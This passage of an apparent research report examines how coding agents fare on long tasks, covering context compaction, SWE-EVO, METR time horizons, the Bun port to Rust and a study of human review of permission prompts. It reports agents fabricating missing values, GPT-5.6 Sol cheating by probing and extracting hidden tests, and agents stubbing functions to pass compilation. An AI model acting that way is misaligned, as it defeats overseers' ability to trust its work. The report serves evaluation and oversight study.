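The straight line is partly a result of the test's design, because the eight changes were unrelated. In a real program, one forgotten fact about the date library could break invoices, tax reports and payroll together. The researchers also withheld the facts from the beginning, so the test measures the effect of losing facts, not how often compaction loses them. On SWE-bench Verified, a score based on which related files the agent had read shortly before an edit predicted success no better than chance. The researchers suggest that models may already have information about these popular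 projects, or that the score measures the wrong links between files.

For a person supervising the agent, how it failed matters more than the number of tests. With all eight values missing, Claude Opus reported in all eight of its trials that it couldn't proceed. Claude Fable did so in six of eight, Claude Sonnet in two and Claude Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex and GLM-5.2 in OpenCode never did, and submitted wrong work instead. In three trials, Haiku created the missing files and made up the values. A reviewer would see a complete change with consistent values and no sign that they were invented.

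### Matching the method to what could be lost

No study has tested the following choices against each other, but they fit the results so far:

| What the session could lose | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old search results and file contents | Masking or deletion in large batches | The agent may have to read them again |
| Rules and the user's requests | Pinning, word for word | The model can still disobey |
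| Failed attempts and reasons for decisions | A summary, or a note written at the time | Either may omit the decisive detail |
| A long search with a short answer | A subagent | Its report may leave out a dependency |
| Facts that several files must agree on | One session that rereads them before each edit | More tokens |
| Progress from one day to the next | Notes in files | Notes go out of date |

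Deleting information from the context is riskier when the agent can't get it back. A file deleted from the context is still in the repository, so the worst outcome is usually another search. But if the user said an hour ago to leave the live database alone, the repository has no record of that instruction.

Gains from one setup don't reliably carry over to another. Summaries raised the resolve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash by three points with thinking off and lowered it by nine with thinking on. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved masking from SWE-agent to OpenHands and kept the same ten-turn window, performance fell sharply. They had to widen the window to 58 turns before masking matched summaries again, possibly because OpenHands keeps failed commands in the history, while SWE-agent removes them. The compression skill in *Context as a Tool* required training one particular model, and *Context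 Window Lifecycle* reports results only for GPT-5.4.

Whether a model follows its instructions can depend on which model writes its summaries. GLM-5.1 rarely broke a rule when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in 53% of episodes when Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek. So a team that switches to a cheaper model only for compaction could change how well the main agent follows its instructions.

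## How success falls as tasks get longer: SWE-EVO and measured interventions

Besides losing a rule in a summary, an agent on a long task may misread one requirement out of twenty, break a feature that used to work, or build on its own earlier mistake. Benchmarks like SWE-bench rarely reveal these failures because each task ends after a single fix.

### From one release to the next

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on larger pieces of work. Each of the 48 tasks starts from a released version of an open-source Python project. The agent has to produce the next release from the release notes and the text of any issues and pull requests linked in them. The developers' own changes average 611 lines in 20.9 files. An average of 874 tests check the result, about 81 for the requested changes and 793 for features that already worked. As on SWE-bench, all of them have to pass.

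The researchers ran 18 models in two harnesses. For some of them, they also list the published SWE-bench Verified score:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-EVO, SWE-agent | SWE-EVO, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | not listed | 25.0% | 25.0% |
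| GLM-4.7 | not listed | 39.6% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.2's resolve rate falls from 72.8% to 22.9%. Le and colleagues also give 25% as the best result on SWE-EVO, but that is GPT-5.4's score, so it shouldn't be compared with GPT-5.2's 72.8%. Their table also lists higher scores for both GLM models in SWE-agent, so 25% isn't the best result.

The GLM scores need confirmation, however. GLM-4.7's 39.6% equals 19 tasks, but Le and colleagues report that about 64% of the tasks were not resolved by any combination of model and harness, which leaves only 17 resolved tasks. Either the 64% figure omits the GLM runs or one of the figures is wrong.

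SWE-EVO has 48 tasks, so each is worth about two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% runs from 14.9% to 38.8%, which makes the ranking of the models unreliable. The drop in scores from single issues to releases is much too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from inflated SWE-bench scores, since OpenAI found that models had seen some of those problems in training. By late 2026, all these models are several releases old.

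### One long task or several short ones

An agent could score much lower on releases than on single issues even if its performance doesn't decline during the task. Suppose a release consists of *k* separate issues and GPT-5.2 resolves each with the 72.8% probability it has on SWE-bench Verified. The chance of resolving all of them is 0.728ᵏ, which reaches 22.9% at *k* = 4.6. Bundling four or five ordinary issues into one all-or-nothing task would produce the whole drop from 72.8% to 22.9%.

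Many of the releases contain more than that. The tasks that no agent resolved had 14.8 linked pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. For 15 issues, the formula gives less than 1%. The formula assumes that the issues are independent, equally hard and all covered by tests, which won't be exactly true of real releases. Even so, the result means that SWE-EVO scores alone are not evidence that agents lose track of what they're doing in long tasks.

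A score for partial progress could help settle this, and Le and colleagues calculate one called Fix Rate. It is the share of initially failing tests that the agent's change makes pass, but drops to zero if any previously passing test now fails. An agent that completed 19 of 20 changes correctly and broke one old feature with the last would score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

The researchers had GPT-5 mini read the records of unresolved SWE-agent runs and assign a main cause of failure to each. For GPT-5, over 60% of failures fell under instruction following, meaning the agent had misread or ignored part of the request. Weaker models more often wrote incorrect code, misused tools or got stuck in loops. No person has checked these labels, so they are only a rough guide.

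Missing information in the request seems to explain little. When Le and colleagues withheld the linked issues and pull requests and gave agents only the release notes, scores dropped modestly. It is harder to rule out that agents failed to find relevant code, because the researchers didn't measure which parts of the repository the agents opened. In *ContextBench*, GPT-5 failed to retrieve about 40% of the necessary lines for a single issue, and a release offers many more chances to overlook something. The limit of 100 model calls per task may also have mattered, since a task involving 21 files leaves fewer than five calls per file for searching, reading, editing and testing combined.

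### Agents extending their own code

On SWE-EVO, the agent starts from code that experienced developers wrote. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start with an empty folder and repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark's 36 problems contain 196 checkpoints, each adding new requirements. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then for searching by code structure, and finally for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

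The agent can't see the tests or the later requirements. It also begins every checkpoint in a new session, with only the code carried over. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score of the 15 models:

| Measure | Tests that must pass | GPT-5.5, checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | All, including those from earlier checkpoints | 14.8% (29 of 196) |
| In isolation | All tests for the new requirements | 28.1% (55) |
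| Core | Only tests of behavior stated or shown in the specification | 66.8% (131) |

No model got through any problem without failing a test. The difference between the strict and isolated scores shows how many failures involve only older features. At 26 of its 167 failed checkpoints, or about a sixth, GPT-5.5 met every new requirement but failed a test of an older feature, either because of an old mistake or because it had just broken something. At the other 141, it got at least one new requirement wrong.

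Earlier code can also make new requirements harder to meet, though this is more difficult to measure. Across all models, the share of checkpoints passing the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as problems progressed, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. But the later requirements may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code with a clean version, because they want to see the consequences of its own decisions, so their results don't show how well an agent would do at a late checkpoint if it started from good code.

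They also measured how the code itself changed. Their main measure, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every condition. Each function gets a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose an agent writes the Auckland invoice export with a separate branch for each country instead of using the customer's stored time zone. The function reaches 100 lines and a CC of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The program's other ten functions each have 16 lines and a CC of 2, which gives them a mass of 8 each, or 80 together. The erosion is 200/280, or 0.71, which is close to the average for most of the models in the benchmark.

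Erosion increased during 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code, increased during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories.

Prompting for clean code reduced initial erosion by up to 62%, but the code still deteriorated at the same rate as it did without those prompts. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points. The drop in correctness suggests that messy code was not the main reason for the failures. However, the problems have only three to eight checkpoints, and the effects of messy code may appear much later in a real project.

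Judging by the two benchmarks together, misreading requirements seems to be the most common problem, at least for stronger models. The benchmarks can't cleanly separate missing context from accumulated errors, because the same mistake can involve both. For example, an agent that starts a new session without knowing why a date function returns universal time may change it. Missing context would have caused that error, and the next session could build on it.

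### A hundred steps at 99% reliability

A simple model shows how quickly small errors can add up, and how much checking can help. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and checks catch and repair a share *c* of the errors. The chance of finishing with no error left is

*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
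|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |

Catching half of an agent's errors doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, as would using a model that makes half as many mistakes.

The model assumes that any uncorrected error ruins the whole task, that all steps are equally risky and that errors are independent. It also assumes that every repair is immediate, complete and free of new errors. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. Many of their errors are harmless, such as a search that finds nothing, while a single misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step.

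The most important assumption is that errors are independent. If 1% of all steps go wrong but the errors all occur in one task out of a hundred, 99% of tasks succeed, rather than the 37% expected if errors were spread independently. Repeated checks can also share a weakness. If no test covers the tax reports, the test suite will miss an error in them even if it runs after every edit.

### Testing the constant-risk assumption

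METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has data that can test this model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. An AI model attempts over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and METR calculates the task length at which the AI model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, so it is always shorter.

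If an agent ran the same risk of failure in every minute of work (counted in human time), its success rate on a task of length *t* would be

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32*h*. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Constant risk would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27.

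METR fits a curve on which each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. The odds fall from 4:1 at 27 minutes to 1:1 at 289 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings, so each doubling cuts them by about a third. The following values come from that curve and from the constant-risk formula, not from separate measurements:

| Task length | Success with constant risk | Success on the fitted curve |
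|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The agent fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant risk of failure would predict, so length explains only part of the difficulty. Some ten-minute tasks require knowledge or skill that the model lacks, and some long tasks are routine work it does well.

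Even a small share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If Claude Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of the tasks, whatever their length, and had a constant risk of failure per minute on the rest, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes, the figure METR found. This explanation is too simple, since it predicts about 15% success on 16-hour tasks, well below the fitted curve. But it shows why a longer 50% horizon doesn't guarantee that short tasks have become safe to leave unchecked.

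The same pattern appears with a newer model. The Decoder reported that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A constant risk of failure would imply an 80% horizon of at least five hours. Naam, a technology writer, puts METR's 80% figure at three hours in one article and four in another.

Measurements on tasks this long are also less certain. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so one or two results could change the estimate substantially.

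### When the agent cheats

The horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

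METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as they did on METR's original chart, that gap equals a year and a half of progress.

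Each treatment has a different bias. Counting cheating attempts as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

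The standard method is the most useful for someone relying on the agent's code. If an agent makes the Auckland export test pass by changing the expected date in the test, the invoices are still wrong. This is worse than an ordinary failure because the passing test hides the error. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate measured in one harness may not apply to another.

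### Longer tasks and tasks without a checkable answer

METR's November 2026 results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is secondhand, from a report in The Information, and doesn't show how reliable the models are on shorter tasks.

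The update also has more open-ended tasks, and the models did much worse on some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In programming, a test can check whether an invoice has the right date, but deciding whether the export routine should handle time zones at all takes judgment. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence that an agent can make such decisions alone.

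### How often researchers step in at OpenAI

In METR's tests, nobody helps the model when it goes wrong, whereas at work a person often does. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the coding agents that its own researchers used from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

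Success rates generally rose during this period. But in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

An intervention could be a correction, an answer to a question or a change of mind, and OpenAI doesn't say how many were of each kind. A task without one may have gone smoothly, or the researcher may not have been watching. The intervention rate therefore depends on how closely people supervise as well as on how often agents make mistakes. The sections on permission prompts and code review discuss whether people notice those mistakes. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may include tasks where an error was hard to see.

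OpenAI updated its data in November with a revised method, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

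This is rapid improvement, although OpenAI acknowledges that part of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learn which requests an agent handles well, its success rate rises even when the model stays the same.

The figures also support the earlier finding that success falls with task length, but more slowly than constant risk predicts, this time in real work. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long, so with constant risk their success rate should be the square of the first group's, which is 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%.

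The type of work made at least as much difference as doubling the length. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing software to run finished models. TechRadar adds that work an agent has apparently finished can still contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. A classifier might count some of that work as a success.

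### A 15-minute horizon?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how long agents can work unassisted. He reads OpenAI's September charts as showing that unassisted agents succeed on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and that their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is about 15 minutes. Using a rule of thumb that links METR's results to a general capability index, he estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol has a benchmark horizon of about four hours, which is 16 times as long.

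Naam's November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, shows a wider gap. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. His benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Some of this gap may come from different ways of estimating human time. Naam notes that METR's times describe a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume their own expert staff, adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. It isn't clear that they do, and ten is the upper end of the range.

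The choice of 80% also makes the real-world horizon look especially short. Agents succeed in only 86% of even the shortest tasks, so they start close to the threshold, and a few more unclear requests could shorten the horizon a lot. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this. It is roughly two or three hours in OpenAI's October figures, compared with the work week of about 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is still more than tenfold, so Naam's main point holds at either threshold, although the exact ratio changes.

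Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the 15-minute figure. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's view with a METR report estimating that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of the day's work, as long as the researcher notices when to correct it.

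## Porting Bun from Zig to Rust: half a million lines and one supervisor

A large project doesn't need an agent that can work alone for weeks if someone can divide the work into short tasks and check each result. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest well-documented attempt at this. Sumner created Bun, which runs, bundles and tests JavaScript code and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Over 11 days in May 2026, he supervised about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code that translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust.

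Sumner's employer, Anthropic, has a large stake in the result. It bought Bun in December 2025, Claude Code runs on Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic sells. Anyone can inspect the code on GitHub, but he is the only source for the costs and for the description of his own reading.

Sumner wanted to switch languages because of memory errors. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves after use. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because some code released it too early, twice or never. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes, except in passages that programmers mark as "unsafe".

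### How the agents shared the work

At ten tokens per line, Bun's Zig code comes to about 5.4 million tokens, more than five times a million-token context window. No agent could have all of it in context, so Sumner divided it by file, and each of the 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file.

Translating files separately works only if the agents make the same decisions about anything the files share. Suppose one file opens a network connection and another closes it. If both agents assume their own file must release the connection's memory, the program releases it twice. Zig programmers often leave it implicit which part of the code has this responsibility, but Rust requires them to make it explicit.

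Sumner therefore prepared two shared documents before the translation began. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide, PORTING.md. Agents then traced how the program uses every field of every data structure and recorded in a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, how long the memory behind each field must stay valid. Other agents looked for contradictions between the two documents, and Sumner read both documents too. Unlike the repository overviews in the AGENTS.md trials, these documents contained decisions that an agent couldn't have found by reading one file.

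Sumner first tried the process on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The writer had the Zig original, the guide and its own reasoning in context. The reviewers worked in separate contexts without that reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner says at one point that a reviewer got only the changed lines, but he also describes reviewers comparing the Rust file with the Zig file and both documents, so what they saw probably varied by stage.

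The full run went wrong within about two minutes, when agents working in the same folder disrupted each other's work with Git commands that set aside or discard uncommitted changes. Giving every agent its own copy of the repository would have filled the disk, so Sumner split 64 agents evenly among four copies. In the workflow, he forbade slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and every Git command except committing a specific file. These bans were only instructions, but when Bun's stress tests later overloaded the machine, he set memory and processor limits through the operating system. The machine still crashed several times.

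Some problems span multiple files. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 separately compiled units, called crates, but crates can't depend on each other in a circle, and parts of Bun did. One workflow decided where the interdependent code should go and recorded the decisions, and another moved it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow ran the compiler on one crate at a time, sorted the errors by file and gave them to agents to fix, so no agent had to read the whole list. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that this phase took about 12 hours, but it puts the number of errors at only 1,600.

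### Cost

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Input tokens, not cached | 5.9 billion |
| Input tokens read from the cache | 72 billion |
| Output tokens | 690 million |
| Cost at API prices | About $165,000 |
| Lines added in the final change | 1,009,272 |

The port used about 145,000 input tokens for every line of Zig, 92% of them from the cache. It produced nearly 700 output tokens per added line, about 70 times the length of the line itself. The rest must have been reasoning, reviews, commands and code that agents later replaced. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. The $165,000 doesn't include his own time, the machines or the years of work that went into the tests.

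### What checked the code, and what Sumner read

The Zig version determined most of what the Rust version should do. The compiler checked that the parts of the new code were compatible, but an agent can get code to compile without finishing the port. When asked to get all the crates to compile, agents replaced some failing functions with stubs and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

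The reviewers also caught errors that the compiler had accepted. In one case, Rust code called a C library to close a data channel and then freed the channel's memory. The library closes channels after a short delay, so it would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again. The port was supposed to prevent this kind of bug, but Rust's compiler couldn't detect it because the later use and second freeing happened in C.

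The test suite was the broadest check. The Bun team had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. If the tests had been in Zig, agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in the program and its tests. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which check about 1.4 million results. Failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On May 14, all tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the code.

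Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he confirmed himself that they were running. But Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics had found tests altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both can be true. Sumner gives the example of a test that passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory and read the file without an error, so the test failed. Changing that test would be reasonable, but a reviewer would have to look at each altered test to know whether the change was justified.

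Sumner didn't read the whole port. Reading every added line would have meant reading more than one per second for 11 days without sleep. He read the shared documents, monitored the agents' output, and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. He also compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original, though he doesn't say how much. When he found a problem, he usually changed the workflow's instructions rather than the code, so that the correction applied to all the remaining files. This uses one person's attention efficiently, but it can easily miss mistakes that don't form a pattern.

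### Bugs that got through

By July 8, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Sumner attributes most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression it checks, while Rust release builds omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One such expression also registered a file for live updates during web development. The Rust line would have looked like a faithful translation to a reviewer comparing it with the original, but the feature worked in debug builds and broke in the released program.

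Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had set a storage size to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This placeholder lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The file contained the information needed to fix this, but no later step acted on it.

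Nineteen regressions is low for half a million lines, but that counts only the ones people had found while the port was still a preview. All of them got past the test suite, and probably past two reviewers each. The reviewers ran on the same model as the writers, so they may have had the same blind spots. Sumner doesn't report what share of errors they caught.

*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a report on GitHub, describes a different kind of fault, found two days after the merge. A function could return a reference to memory the program had already released, although the code presented the function as safe to call. The proposed fix was to mark it as unsafe. Tests of behavior are poorly suited to finding this fault because the existing callers may all use the function correctly. Miri, a tool that detects such errors in running Rust code, has the same limitation because, according to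 Rust's documentation, it can only judge the executions it observes. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe sections, and the compiler's guarantees depend on those sections being correct.

### Criticism and later releases

Zig's creator raised the most important objection. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how a test suite that failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig version could be enough to approve a million unreviewed lines of Rust. He isn't neutral, since his relationship with the Bun team had soured and its donations of $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation had stopped. But he is right that passing the tests doesn't make the program correct. It shows only that the two versions agree on the behavior the tests cover. That is most of what a port needs, but the 19 regressions show that the tests missed some differences. "Unreviewed" is accurate only in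 the sense that no person read all of the code.

Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version (feeding it random input to provoke crashes) around the clock. He says the whole team told him they weren't fuzzing anything, but neither man offers records. Kelley argues that some of the improvements Sumner lists, such as smaller program files, came from work the team could have done in Zig.

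That last criticism applies to the stable release too. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced it on August 20 in *Bun 1.4*, reporting over 2,900 fixed issues and half the processor use in Claude Code. They credit the lower processor use to changes in memory management and garbage collection, not to Rust. The best evidence for the port itself is more modest. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occurred in July's preview. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had a memory leak and a database connection failure with the old version, and one of its engineers says the Rust version handled both perfectly. Prisma was launching a product on the Rust version, so it also had a commercial interest.

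Anthropic had been using the port for two months by then. Sumner says that Claude Code has included it since June 17 and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found the version number 1.4.0, which Bun had not yet released.

Users outside Anthropic waited longer. In Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*|

In a critical post from just before the release, a longtime user lists the dates that Sumner had announced and missed, and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. In one month, a bot made 15,800 commits to the project and Sumner made 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Agents were clearly proposing changes faster than the project could accept or reject them, though the backlog doesn't show that anyone merged bad code.

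The latest version, 1.4.3, came out on October 10 and fixed another 166 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). Its main new feature, a TypeScript type checker, is itself a port of an existing program and passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

### A compiler written from scratch

Anthropic had already tried parallel agents on a program with no source code to translate. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions.

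| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 535,496 lines of Zig | No existing code |
| Result | 1,009,272 added lines | About 100,000 lines |
| Agents at once | Up to 64 | 16 |
| API cost | About $165,000 | About $20,000 |
| Person's role during the work | Monitored the agents and corrected the workflows | No active intervention |

The cost per line was similar, at 16 cents for Bun and 20 cents for the compiler, although the models and the kinds of work differed. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Carlini couldn't fix some of its gaps, including the lack of a 16-bit x86 compiler, according to *Link* (2026), a blog summary. Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compares the compiler to "a competent textbook implementation".

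Carlini could leave the agents alone because the requirements were settled. The C language has a published definition, and the compiler could be tested by whether a large existing program such as Linux built and ran. The approach still worked only with nearly perfect automatic checks, according to another summary, *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*.

### Why a port is easier than a new product

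Each agent needs less context for a port. Suppose a team ported the accounting program from the Auckland example. The agent translating the date function would make the new version return universal time because the old one does, and the tax reports would stay correct even if the agent didn't know about the tax module. An agent asked to change the date on invoices has to know about that module, because it is deciding on new behavior.

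The old program also keeps the agents' work consistent, even though they never communicate. Its names, data formats and division of work are already consistent across files, so 64 agents can each preserve their own piece and the parts will mostly fit together. Where the old code left something open, as with memory in Bun, someone had to decide it in writing first.

Suppose the team wants a refund feature, and nobody has decided whether a partial refund changes the original invoice or creates a new one. Two agents working on different parts could choose differently, and each could write tests that confirm its own choice. A reviewing agent could point out the conflict, but it would have no old program to check against. Someone who knows the business has to decide, and may not realize a decision is needed until the feature is in use. The supervisor then has to follow what the agents are building,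 whereas Sumner could spend most of his time on the process.

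## Approving an agent's actions: the Claude Code permission study

Sumner had up to 64 agents working at once, so he couldn't have approved every command himself. A developer with one agent can approve every command, but many stop doing so as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions from when Claude Code required approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 did so in over 40%.

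Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. In this study, a turn is all the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops, so it can include many model calls. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Both rates can rise because automatic approval changes how a person stops a mistake. A developer who approves each action could have refused the Auckland agent's edit to the date function when prompted, but one using automatic approval would have had to notice the edit and interrupt the agent.

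This switch probably explains only part of the increase. If it were the only cause, doubling the share of sessions with full automatic approval from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in all others. That gap is very wide, so other things probably changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since many others will have stopped using the program by then.

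Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. The reasons for interrupting partly support that. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed while nobody was watching.

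Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the model recognizes that it is unsure. The Auckland agent had no reason to ask about its first edit because it didn't know the tax module existed.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) describes an experiment on how well people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text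 of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that decides on actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
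|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either a tester or the classifier block each command would have stopped 943 of them (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. People reviewing at this level of attention are therefore a poor backup for the classifier, because they tend to miss the same commands it does.

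The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

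In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were fine, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The experiment is more informative because participants should have rejected every planted command.

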